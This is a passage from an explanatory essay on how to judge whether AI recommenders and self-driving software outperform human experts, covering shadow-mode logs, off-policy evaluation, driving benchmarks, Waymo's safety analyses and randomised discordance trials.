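Experts may also choose differently when a patient's care depends on their choice. In 2021, McIntosh and colleagues tested software that planned radiotherapy for prostate cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, radiation oncologists in a blinded study compared the software's plans with those of human specialists, graded each plan and picked the one they would use. They did this first in a simulation with 50 past patients and then with new patients awaiting treatment.

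The doctors found 89% of the software's plans acceptable overall and preferred them to the human plans in 72% of comparisons, according to the study's abstract on the French cancer site cancer.fr. The share they found acceptable fell from 92% in the simulation to 86% with real patients, but the share they selected for treatment fell much further, from 83% to 61%. The drop in selection was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers couldn't fully account for it, according to Hospital Healthcare.

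The doctors still chose the software's plans in most of the comparisons, but a hospital that had relied on the simulation would have expected them to do so much more often. The doctors may have known things about their own patients that weren't in the plan, or been more cautious when they were responsible for the result. The software is long out of date, but the problem comes from the judging, so newer software doesn't remove it.

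A small study of proton therapy for throat cancer had a similar result. Van Bruggen, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) report in *Proceedings to the 61st Annual Conference of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group* that blinded reviewers preferred the AI's plan for all ten past patients but for only five of eight new ones. With so few patients, chance could explain the difference.

### Putting experts' guesses into the estimate

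Instead of asking which recommendation is better, a hospital can ask experts what would have happened if the doctors had followed the AI. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, call such a guess a counterfactual annotation and show how to use it in off-policy evaluation. If the AI gives one definite recommendation per case and experts annotate every disagreement, the simplest version of their method is:

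AI's estimated value = (sum of actual outcomes in agreement cases + sum of guessed outcomes in disagreement cases) / number of cases

In the hospital example, experts with perfect judgement would expect 50 deaths if the 160 patients on whom the doctor and the AI disagreed received the AI's treatment. Adding the 62 deaths among patients on whom they agreed gives the correct total of 112. This method can also cover treatments that no doctor gave to patients of that kind, where ordinary reweighting fails because there are no outcomes to reweight.

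Tang and Wiens split each patient's weight between the real outcome and the experts' guesses, so that every patient still counts once. If the guesses were instead added to the log as extra patients, and experts annotated only the 120 hard disagreement cases, hard patients would make up 320 of 1,120 records instead of 200 of 1,000. Even with perfect guesses, the reweighted estimate of mortality under the AI would then be 13.9% instead of 11.2%.

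Errors in the guesses carry straight over into the result:

error in the AI's estimated value = share of disagreement cases × average error of the guesses

Suppose the experts don't know who was frail and expect 30% of the 120 hard patients to die after surgery, instead of the true 40%. They then predict 12 too few deaths, and the estimate again shows the AI exactly tied with the doctors.

Sequences of decisions are harder still. The expert has to imagine what would happen if the AI made not only this decision but every later one, although a doctor will more naturally imagine the usual care from then on. Tang and Wiens measured the effect on a simulated sepsis ward where they knew the right answer:

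| Guesses used | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.113 |
| Perfect guesses, added as extra patients | 0.128 |
| Perfect guesses, properly weighted | 0.013 |
| Guesses that assume usual care afterwards, properly weighted | 0.070 |
| The same, after a correction for that assumption | 0.028 |

Even the flawed guesses helped when properly weighted. But a computer generated all of them, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate real clinicians would be.

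Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, found that adding imperfect guesses can make an estimate worse. They recommend using the guesses only to train the outcome model inside a doubly robust estimator, then correcting that model with real outcomes. If the propensities are right and there is overlap, the estimate is unbiased even when the guesses are biased. In their simulations, guesses that were wrong in a consistent direction did much more damage than noisy ones, since noise tends to average out. A blind spot shared by all the experts would produce consistent errors of this kind.

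The correction can make the estimate worse when the record leaves out something important. Suppose the experts rightly say that 40% of the frail patients would die after surgery. Using their guesses and the real operations, the model predicts 36% mortality for all hard patients, or 72 deaths. It predicts about 29 deaths among the 80 who did have surgery, but only 24 occurred. The correction treats the gap as model error, subtracts 12 deaths, and brings the estimate back to the wrong answer of 100. The guarantee holds only if the recorded features explain the doctors' choices, as ignorability requires. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to trust the experts or the record, and using the doubly robust estimator means trusting the record.

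Experts' time is expensive, so Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, had language models make the guesses. The models predicted a patient's potassium or sodium level after a different dose, and a formula scored how close that level was to normal. This usually improved the estimates, most of all when the policy under evaluation differed greatly from the doctors' practice, though extra guesses eventually stopped helping. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well predict better. But survival after an operation is much harder to predict than a potassium level, which responds to a dose fairly predictably. A blood test a few hours later also shows whether the potassium predictions were right for the doses actually given.

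*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) works out which guesses are worth paying for when sources differ in price and reliability. It uses the same kind of doubly robust estimator, so a biased guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. A guess helps most where the AI often recommends an action that doctors rarely took, and least where real outcomes are already plentiful. In the paper's tests, choosing guesses this way reduced the mean squared error by about 21% in a simulated clinic and 11% in an education task, compared with using no guesses.

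Collecting more guesses can also do harm. Suppose the hospital trains its model on 80 real operations on hard patients, and the guesses vary as much as real outcomes but are 10 percentage points too high on average. By Xiang and colleagues' formula for the error, about 12 guesses would be best, and more than about 30 would be worse than none. To work this out, the hospital has to estimate how biased its experts are, which it can do by asking them about patients whose outcomes it already knows. That check works only for treatments that doctors sometimes gave. If nobody ever operated on a frail patient, the hospital can't measure how wrong its experts are about such operations.

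## Evidence from cars that log what they would have done

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would carry self-driving hardware, and that the software would run in shadow mode while people drove. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported the plan from a conference call with Elon Musk, the chief executive. The system would log when it might have avoided or caused an accident if it had been driving. Musk hoped the data would one day show regulators, with statistical significance, that the software would prevent crashes and save lives. Tesla would then let the software take control.

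*Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode* (Automotive Testing Technology International, 2018) quotes at length a letter in which Tesla described its progress to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. By then hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running features in the background. Tesla wrote that it could compare these features with how people drive, and that it was using billions of miles of data to develop its software. It had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year. The published passages include no estimate of how many crashes the software would have prevented or caused.

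Shadow mode is well suited to development because engineers can find and correct errors without knowing how the software's own drive would have ended. If the software would have braked hard on an empty road where thousands of drivers carried on, engineers can look at the recordings, find out what it mistook for an obstacle, and use the scene for training. They can also check some of its forecasts against the log. When the software predicts that a van will pull out, the next few seconds show whether the van did.

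### What Tesla published instead

Tesla does not appear to have published a safety comparison based on its shadow-mode logs. Academic engineers have worked on the idea under the name "silent testing". *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) cites a paper on using it to assess safety, but that paper proposes a method rather than reporting results from a fleet.

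The figures Tesla did publish concern Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. *Tesla's autopilot is better than you, statistically* (2018) cites the first quarterly report, which gave one accident per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot engaged and one per 1.92 million miles without it. These figures compare a human with AI to a human alone, so they are not evidence about the AI alone. There is also confounding by difficulty, because people use Autopilot mainly on highways, where accidents are rarer, as Electrek's *Tesla updates Autopilot safety numbers; almost 9x safer than average driving* (2019) points out. Comparisons with the average American car have the further problem that Teslas are newer.

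Some invented rates show how much the type of road could matter. Suppose Teslas have 0.25 accidents per million miles on highways and 0.75 on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If highways make up 90% of the miles driven with Autopilot and 45% of the miles driven without it, there would be one accident per 3.33 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.90 million without. A system with no effect on safety would have produced almost exactly Tesla's figures. The real rates may be different, but Tesla would have had to report each type of road separately to rule out this explanation.

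### After the first disagreement

Driving is an awkward treatment task because each decision comes a fraction of a second after the last one and depends on the car's position after it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with another car 25 metres behind it at the same speed. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The software in shadow mode would brake, slowing the car by 4 metres per second every second until it stopped. The driver judges that the pedestrian will wait, and drives on without incident.

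| Seconds after the disagreement | Actual speed (m/s) | Speed under the software (m/s) | Distance between the actual and the imagined car (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

The cameras keep sending the software the view from the actual car. After two seconds, that car is 8 metres ahead of where it would be if the software were driving, and it is moving much faster. The log may show the software recommending harder and harder braking, although if it had been driving, it might already have detected the pedestrian stepping back and eased off the brakes. Only the first recommendation is certain to be one the software would have made while driving.

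The driver behind is a bigger problem. If that driver brakes as hard as the car in front, the gap needed to avoid a collision is the speed multiplied by the reaction time. At 20 metres per second with a 25-metre gap, a driver who reacts within 1.25 seconds stops in time, but one who takes 1.5 seconds hits the car in front. Whether the software's choice would have been harmless caution or caused a crash therefore depends on how quickly the driver behind would have reacted, which is unknown because that driver never had to.

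Averaging over a large fleet doesn't remove the difficulty. Musk wanted to count both the accidents that the software would have avoided and those it would have caused, but the log contains only accidents that happened while humans were driving. Suppose a fleet records 2,000 crashes over a billion miles, and engineers conclude from the recordings that the software would have braked early enough to prevent 1,500 of them. The software would appear to reduce crashes by 75%, but that figure leaves out any crashes it would have caused.

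The same log also contains, say, 10 million moments when the software would have acted differently from a driver who arrived safely. If one in 5,000 of these would have ended in a crash, the software would have caused 2,000 new crashes, for a total of 2,500, which is 25% more than the human drivers had. If it were one in 50,000, there would be 200 new crashes and a total of 700, which is 65% fewer. The log would be the same in both cases. Nearly all driving ends safely, so nearly all of the disagreements are with drivers who didn't crash, and the crashes that engineers can study are a small sample that favours the software. Reweighting can't help much either, because a drive consists of thousands of decisions and the software would rarely agree with the driver on all of them.

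### Does driving like a person mean driving well?

Engineers call a test open-loop if the software receives recorded data and its output never moves the car. The usual measure is the distance between the path the software proposes and the path the human took. In a closed-loop test, the software controls the car, in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. Shadow mode is an open-loop test in live traffic. Distance from the human path is a finer version of the agreement rate, and researchers can check how useful it is by running the same software through both kinds of test.

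In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) studied 45 models that steered from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed when it steered the car itself. Among the half of the models with the smallest errors, in a town and weather they had not met in training, the correlation had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Of two models with similar errors on the recordings, one completed most trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Their average errors could still be similar because a single large error at a junction hardly changes an average over thousands of frames.

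They also checked whether an engineer who chose the model with the lowest error on recordings would have chosen the best one. They made 12 comparisons, each between two to four versions of a model. The version with the lowest mean squared error, the usual measure, drove best in six of them. Choosing at random would have found the best version about four times. Choosing by a measure that counted only errors that were large relative to the turn would have found it ten times.

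The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from two side-facing cameras, which resemble what a car's camera would record after the car had drifted off course. This suggests that ordinary shadow-mode logs lack such views. Competent drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the logs provide little evidence of whether the software could recover if the car drifted.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found something worse than a weak relationship. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which scores planners from 0 to 100 both for predicting the human's path over eight seconds and for driving safely and making progress when in control:

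| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned; sees only its lane and its own motion) | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| IDM (a car-following rule more than 20 years old) | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (tries out 15 variants of that rule and picks the best) | 42 | 92 |
| Exact copy of the human's path | 100 | 80 |

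The planner that best predicted the human driver received no information about other road users. Most of the time people follow their lane, so a planner can predict them well without detecting the cars it might hit. Dauner and colleagues then built a hybrid that drove exactly like PDM-Closed but reported a different path beyond the next two seconds, a part of the path that the simulated car's controls ignore. Its open-loop score was 84, double PDM-Closed's 42. A company that measured safety by closeness to human drivers could improve its results in the same way.

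In the last row, a copy of the human's path scored 94 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 80 when they reacted. Even the human's own path does less well when the traffic differs from what the human met.

The closed-loop scores are also biased. PDM-Closed chooses among its options with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's, and the simulated traffic follows the same kind of rule as PDM-Closed. It also never changes lanes, and it received perfect information about its surroundings. Its score of 92 therefore doesn't show that old rules beat learned software on real roads, but the failure of the open-loop score is much harder to dismiss.

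### Newer benchmarks

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared 83 planners and confirmed that distance from the human path has almost no correlation with closed-loop scores. Open-loop tests did better when they instead checked whether the planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress within the next few seconds, which explained about 70% of the variation in closed-loop scores.

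They then added a second stage. They reconstructed each scene in three dimensions from recorded images and produced views from various points along the road, up to 2 metres to either side of where the human had ended up. Each planner had to continue from these positions, and its results counted most at the positions nearest to where its first plan would have taken it. The share explained rose to 80%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing what the test measured, which anyone with a shadow-mode log can do easily. Some of the correlation is built in, because the two scores share several ingredients, such as collisions and progress. The closed-loop scores also came from a simulator.

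Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, matched published results from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one that runs in CARLA:

| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop score | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | −0.36 | 7 |
| NAVSIM's combined safety and progress score | 0.90 | 8 |
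| Progress alone | 0.83 | 8 |
| Avoiding collisions alone | 0.45 | 8 |

The first figure seems to be a mistake, because the seven published pairs of results give −0.14. Neither number would be statistically distinguishable from zero with so few methods, and neither rules out a fairly strong relationship. The 0.90 is better established, though with eight methods the true value could be as low as about 0.5.

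Collision-avoidance scores did little to predict closed-loop results. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5, so the scores barely separated them. The most cautious method, SafeDrive, had the best collision score but came fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalises slow driving. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small hesitation over four seconds can grow over a whole route, as the car misses a green light, falls behind and runs out of time. They also note that the other cars in NAVSIM repeat their recorded movements, so cutting in front of one looks safer than it is. The closed-loop ranking depends partly on how heavily the test's designers chose to penalise slowness.

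One result is encouraging for shadow mode. Wang and colleagues cite work by a Waymo team in which errors on recorded data and closed-loop failures fell together as models of one family grew, though this relationship did not hold between different families. A company might therefore use its logs to check whether a new version of its own software is an improvement, even if it can't use them to show that either version is safer than a driver.

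The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they can't capture accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives. If a driver waits behind a parked lorry and the software would have gone safely round it, the distance between the two paths counts as an error. The problem also affects newer models and harder traffic. *LaWanle* (November 2026) notes that in tests built around dangerous events, strong results on recordings do not carry over to closed-loop driving.

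Simulators also need checking. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's measure of passenger comfort mostly reflected how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97, and it fell to 0.06 after they corrected the measure.

### Replaying the seconds after a takeover

Simulation can supply the missing part of a log by letting the software's car leave the recorded path. The result is more believable when less has to be simulated. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used simulation in a favourable setting, because its software was already driving, with a trained person behind the wheel who could take over. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the aim as estimating how the system would have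 performed with nobody there to step in.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a person ready to take over, and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. To estimate what would have happened without each takeover, the researchers started a simulation from the car's position and speed just before the person intervened, and ran the software version that the car was using that day. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checked again.

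More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The study counted every touch, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and found 47 contacts:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| One vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
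| Total | 18 | 29 |

The simulated column includes two contacts that really happened but would have been more severe without the takeover, according to the simulation. Without the simulations, the record would have left out 27 of the 47 contacts, or 57%, and given a misleading picture of the rest. The people behind the wheel could prevent most collisions at junctions but could do little about a car approaching from behind. Five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle were simulated. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Other road users had broken a rule or made an error in nearly all of the 47.

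The rear-end contacts resemble the braking example. In 15 of the 16, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, five times while the Waymo car was slowing or waiting to turn. A shadow-mode log from human drivers would contain no such events, because nobody in it was following a Waymo car.

Schwall and colleagues say their simulations can predict what could have happened but not exactly what would have. Some of the 29 predicted contacts might never have occurred, and some takeovers that looked harmless might have ended in a collision if another driver had been distracted. Their model gives every road user a single fixed response, although reaction times vary between people. The order of the steps also introduces a bias. They apply the model of human reactions only after the first check has found an overlap, so it can rule out a predicted contact but can't identify one caused by another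 driver swerving or braking. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't test it.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a simulation based on a shadow-mode log would be. Waymo's software had driven the car into each situation, so the researchers had to simulate only the few seconds after the takeover. In shadow mode, a person has driven the car into every situation, and the simulation has to cover everything from the first disagreement between the software and the driver onwards. It also has to cover millions of uneventful miles, not just the moments when a trained observer was worried enough to intervene.

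The takeovers don't measure how well people normally drive. Waymo selected its operators for their good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness, and their only job was to watch for danger. Schwall and colleagues warn against treating the operators' performance as that of ordinary drivers.

### Driving world models

A driving world model is a newer kind of simulator, a neural network that generates video of what a car's cameras would see next, given the last few frames and a planned path. Developers often say these models can show what would have happened if a car had acted differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested that claim in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (August 2026).

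A real road can't show what would have happened if a car had driven differently, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to run the same scene several times. In each of 186 cases, the runs began with the same 1.5 seconds of video. In the first run, the car followed its original path and something happened, such as another car emerging from a side street. In the second, the same thing happened, but the test car sped up, slowed down or stopped. In the third, the test car drove as it had in the second, but the event didn't happen. Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, then predicted one second of the second run. A prediction scored 1 if it matched the second run and 0 if it matched the third.

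When the models received only the shared video and the new path, their average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the model and the method of comparing images. Their videos looked convincing but tended to leave out the other car. Nothing in the first second and a half showed that the car was about to emerge, and the models had not received the part of the original recording that did. When the researchers copied the relevant parts of that recording into the new camera view and let the models fill in the rest, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70.

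Shadow-mode trials should therefore use the whole log, including which cars pulled out and which pedestrians stepped into the road after each disagreement. A simulation that starts from the moment of disagreement and ignores the later log discards this information. That is a serious mistake when judging a particular incident, but it matters less when estimating a policy value, which is an average. A simulator that reproduced none of the individual cars could still estimate the crash rate correctly if cars pulled out of side streets as often in its videos as on real roads, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they do.

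The score also penalizes errors fairly lightly. When the researchers substituted evidence from a different case with a similar event, the score was still between 0.58 and 0.64, only slightly below the 0.64 to 0.67 for the corresponding test with the right case. A separate measure of how closely the images matched did detect the error. The other road users in the benchmark also follow a script for one second, whatever the test car does. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed, but who keeps walking in the reconstructed video. Copying other people's recorded movements gives the wrong result when they would have reacted to the change. In the braking example, the driver behind would drive through the stopping car at full speed.

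### Cars in control

Waymo no longer has to rely on simulated takeovers, because its cars carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

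This reverses the problem of shadow mode. Waymo's records show what happened when the AI drove, including how everyone around it reacted, but not what would have happened if people had driven the same trips. Waymo has to estimate that from data on other human drivers, so the result depends on how comparable those drivers are.

In 2020, Schwall and colleagues had already set out the main difficulties of comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers. The human drivers should face similar roads, speeds and traffic. To compare crash types, Schwall and colleagues used national data from urban roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, which only roughly matched the streets where Waymo operated. The crash counts must also cover the same kinds of events. Waymo can log every touch, but the police never hear about many human crashes. The paper cites an official estimate that 60% of crashes that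 damage only property go unreported. Restricting the comparison to injuries should reduce this gap, but any human injury crashes still missing would bias the result against Waymo, and overcorrecting for them would bias it in Waymo's favor.

People can also disagree about which human drivers to use for comparison. An average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or speeding, and may be in an old car without automatic braking. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis make its streets safer may reasonably compare them with the people who drive there now. A taxi firm deciding whether to replace sober professionals in new cars needs a stricter benchmark, and would probably find a smaller difference.

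The gap is large enough to survive sizeable errors in the benchmark. An 82% reduction means Waymo's cars had 0.18 times the human rate. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be 64%, and it would have to be more than five times too high to erase the advantage. The analysis is the company's own, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat it, but a mismatch that large would be hard to miss. Shadow-mode logs could not provide evidence nearly this good that an AI drives more safely than people.

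Deaths are harder to judge than injuries because they are so rare. Scientific American's *When It Comes to Safety, Autonomous Cars Are Still "Teen Drivers"* cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a failure to show that they match today's vehicles on deaths. At the American average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, and about 5% of the time they would have none by chance. In October 2016, ClimateWire reported Musk's view that a strong case would take about 6 billion autonomous miles. At the worldwide rate he quoted, one death for every 60 million miles, human drivers would have about 100 deaths over that distance, enough to detect a moderate improvement. Waymo's 270 million miles are plenty for judging injuries, but even a record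 with no deaths would be only borderline evidence that its cars kill fewer people.

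## Randomising the cases that shadow mode leaves open

Waymo learned how its software drives by letting it control cars. A hospital can do something similar on a smaller scale by following the AI in a random half of the cases where it disagrees with the doctors. This provides the outcomes missing from a shadow-mode log, without any assumption about why the doctors disagreed. A court can instead randomise whether the judge sees the AI's advice, since the law may require a judge to decide every case.

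### Randomising only the disagreements

The doctor examines the patient and enters a decision. The system locks it before revealing the AI's recommendation, because seeing the recommendation first might shift the doctor's decision towards it. If the two match, the patient gets that treatment. If they differ, a computer picks one at random. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, call this a randomised discordance trial, which they designed to compare two medical tests. Here the doctor and the AI take the place of the tests.

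In the invented hospital, mortality in the disagreement cases was 23.75% with the doctors' treatment and would have been 31.25% with the AI's. The usual formula for the size of a trial is:

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two mortality rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting both directions, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The hospital would need about 555 patients in each group. Since only 16% of its patients produce a disagreement, it would have to log about 7,000 to find them:

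| Design | Mortality rates compared | Patients randomised | Patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise only disagreements | 23.75% and 31.25% | 1,110 | 7,000 |
| Randomise everyone | 10.0% and 11.2% | 20,700 | 20,700 |

Randomising everyone takes so many more patients because 84% of them would get the same treatment in either group. Including them shrinks the difference between the groups from 7.5 percentage points to 1.2, and the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. Hooper and colleagues found a similar advantage in an example from the literature, where the discordance design was nearly four times as efficient in recruitment.

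The smaller trial also does less harm if the AI turns out to be worse. In the example, about 42 more patients would die in the AI's group than in the doctors' group, compared with about 124 if the hospital randomised everyone.

Planning such a trial normally requires many assumptions. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (2025) lists the accuracy of both tests, how common the disease is, and how well treatment works after right and wrong diagnoses. A hospital that has already run a shadow-mode trial knows how often the doctors and the AI disagree and how many of the patients they disagree on die with the doctors' treatment, so it has to guess only the mortality with the AI's treatment. The required sample size still depends heavily on that guess. If the true difference in mortality were half as large, the hospital would need about 4,250 disagreements from about 26,500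 patients.

The design saves much less when an AI gives advice repeatedly. If it recommends a dose every hour and doctors agree nine times out of ten, they will disagree with it at least once within a day for about 92% of patients. A trial could randomise each patient at the first disagreement and follow the assigned adviser from then on, but it would randomise nearly everyone.

### Consent and exclusions

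Half of the randomised patients get a treatment that their own doctor has just decided against. Ethics committees usually allow randomisation only under equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better. The patient's doctor may feel certain. But the hospital's log is compatible with anything from 38 fewer deaths per thousand under the AI to 122 more, so the doctors' confidence is based on their judgement rather than on the outcomes.

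*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (2012) warns that recruitment suffers if staff have to ask for consent after learning that the doctor and the computer disagree. A patient who is told that the doctor recommends drugs, the computer recommends surgery, and the choice will be made at random may well refuse. The hospital can instead ask everyone for consent at admission, when any particular patient is still unlikely to be randomised. The computer can also randomly select which adviser to follow in a disagreement before either has made a recommendation. Hooper and colleagues note that randomising this early prevents selection bias, which could arise if staff learned which adviser would be followed and left some patients out.

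The 2012 review also objects that patients with discordant results differ from other patients, so the findings may not generalise. This objection is weaker when this hospital is deciding which adviser to follow, because patients on whom the two agree don't affect the decision. It matters more for a second hospital, whose doctors may disagree with the AI about different patients.

Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* that staff will know they are treating a disagreement case, which could change the care they give. A surgeon who operates against a colleague's advice, for example, may watch the patient unusually closely. Hot and colleagues also recommend looking at each direction of disagreement separately. An AI might be worth following when it advises against an operation the doctor had planned, but not when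 it advises adding one.

Some disagreements should never be randomised, such as those where one option is a drug the patient is allergic to. The trial's designers should write these exclusions down beforehand, and the log should record every use. Broad exclusions can remove the cases that matter most. Suppose the invented hospital lets its doctors exclude anyone they consider too frail for surgery. They would exclude all 120 hard disagreement patients in every thousand, leaving only the 40 easy ones, for whom the two treatments are equally safe. The trial would find no difference, although letting the AI decide alone would have caused 12 more deaths per thousand.

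That result would be right for an AI whose advice doctors can veto when a patient is frail, which may be the only kind the hospital would ever use. For the AI alone, we could again only put bounds on the effect. Of the 120 excluded patients, 36 died with the doctors' treatment, so the AI could have led to anywhere from 36 fewer deaths per thousand to 84 more.

A hospital that is uneasy about equal odds can follow the AI in only one disagreement in five, chosen at random. It would then need to randomise about 1,810 patients, but only about 360 of them would receive the AI's treatment. The extra deaths in the example would fall from about 42 to 27. An independent committee should check the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

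### A gene test and a clinical formula

The best-known trial to randomise only discordant cases is MINDACT, which evaluated a gene test called MammaPrint in 6,693 women with early breast cancer. *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (2016) reports that each woman received two estimates of her risk, one from the activity of 70 genes in the tumour and one from a formula that used ordinary clinical features. Women at high risk on both estimates received chemotherapy, and women at low risk on both did not. If the estimates disagreed, the doctors followed one chosen at random.

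The most important disagreement concerned the 1,550 women (23.2%) whose clinical risk was high but whose genetic risk was low. Of those who followed the gene test and skipped chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive without distant metastases after five years (95% confidence interval 92.5 to 96.2). The figure was 1.5 percentage points higher for women who had chemotherapy.

MINDACT counted as a success because the lower end of that interval was above the 92% threshold its designers had set in advance. This shows that women who skipped chemotherapy did well, but not that they did as well as they would have with it. According to *Recommendations from the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer for multigene testing*, the hazard ratio for distant metastasis or death with chemotherapy was 0.65, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.10. Chemotherapy might therefore have cut the rate by more than half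 or done nothing.

*The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* (Cardoso and Curigliano, 2018) defends the choice of a threshold on the grounds that a trial large enough to compare the two groups directly would have been impossible to finance and run. The formula above supports this claim, since detecting a difference of 1.5 points at these survival rates would take about 6,000 women with this kind of disagreement, and therefore about 26,000 women in all. Randomising only the disagreements removes the dilution, but detecting a small difference still takes a large trial.

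Still, the trial gave patients a number they could use in deciding whether to have chemotherapy. Cardoso and Curigliano weigh the 1.5-point gap against the long-term harms of chemotherapy, which include severe heart failure and acute leukaemia, each in about 0.5% of patients. A woman could reasonably accept or decline treatment on these figures. The gap was similar with longer follow-up. *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions* (2025) reports 1.3 points after eight years among 658 women in this group whose cancer had reached one to three lymph nodes.

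Both advisers in MINDACT were fixed rules, so unlike a doctor, neither could notice anything about a patient that wasn't in the record. In a trial of an AI against doctors, the randomised cases would include those in which a doctor had noticed something unrecorded, and the outcomes would show how often it mattered.

### Randomising who sees the advice

A court can choose at random the cases in which the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation, as Dane County did, and leave every decision to the judge. Courts are unlikely to choose at random whether to follow the judge or the algorithm.

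If the action changes the outcome, as in medicine, the analyst can simply compare deaths in the half with advice and the half without it. Bail is harder because cash bail hides how a person would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose framework appeared in its final form in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, show that the comparison between the judge with advice and the judge without it has an exact answer anyway. Some invented figures show why:

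| Algorithm | Judge's decision and later conduct | Per 1,000 cases without advice | Per 1,000 cases with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond, behaved well | 430 | 465 |
| Signature bond | Signature bond, misconduct | 110 | 105 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 100 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond, behaved well | 190 | 160 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond, misconduct | 20 | 10 |
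| Cash bail | Cash bail | 150 | 190 |

With advice, the judge makes 115 wrong releases instead of 130. The number of people who had to post cash bail needlessly is unknown in both halves. But because chance decided which cases went into which half, both contain the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, apart from sampling error. The judge released 620 of them without advice and 625 with it. Five more good releases must mean five fewer needless demands for bail, whether the total fell from 100 to 95 or from 200 to 195. The advice therefore prevented 20 errors per thousand cases. The general formula is:

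change in errors = change in releases followed by misconduct − w × change in releases followed by good conduct

The weight w measures how bad needless cash bail is compared with a wrong release, and it is 1 if they are equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told someone "the computer thinks you will run" and that changed the person's behaviour. They also assume that the advice in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in another.

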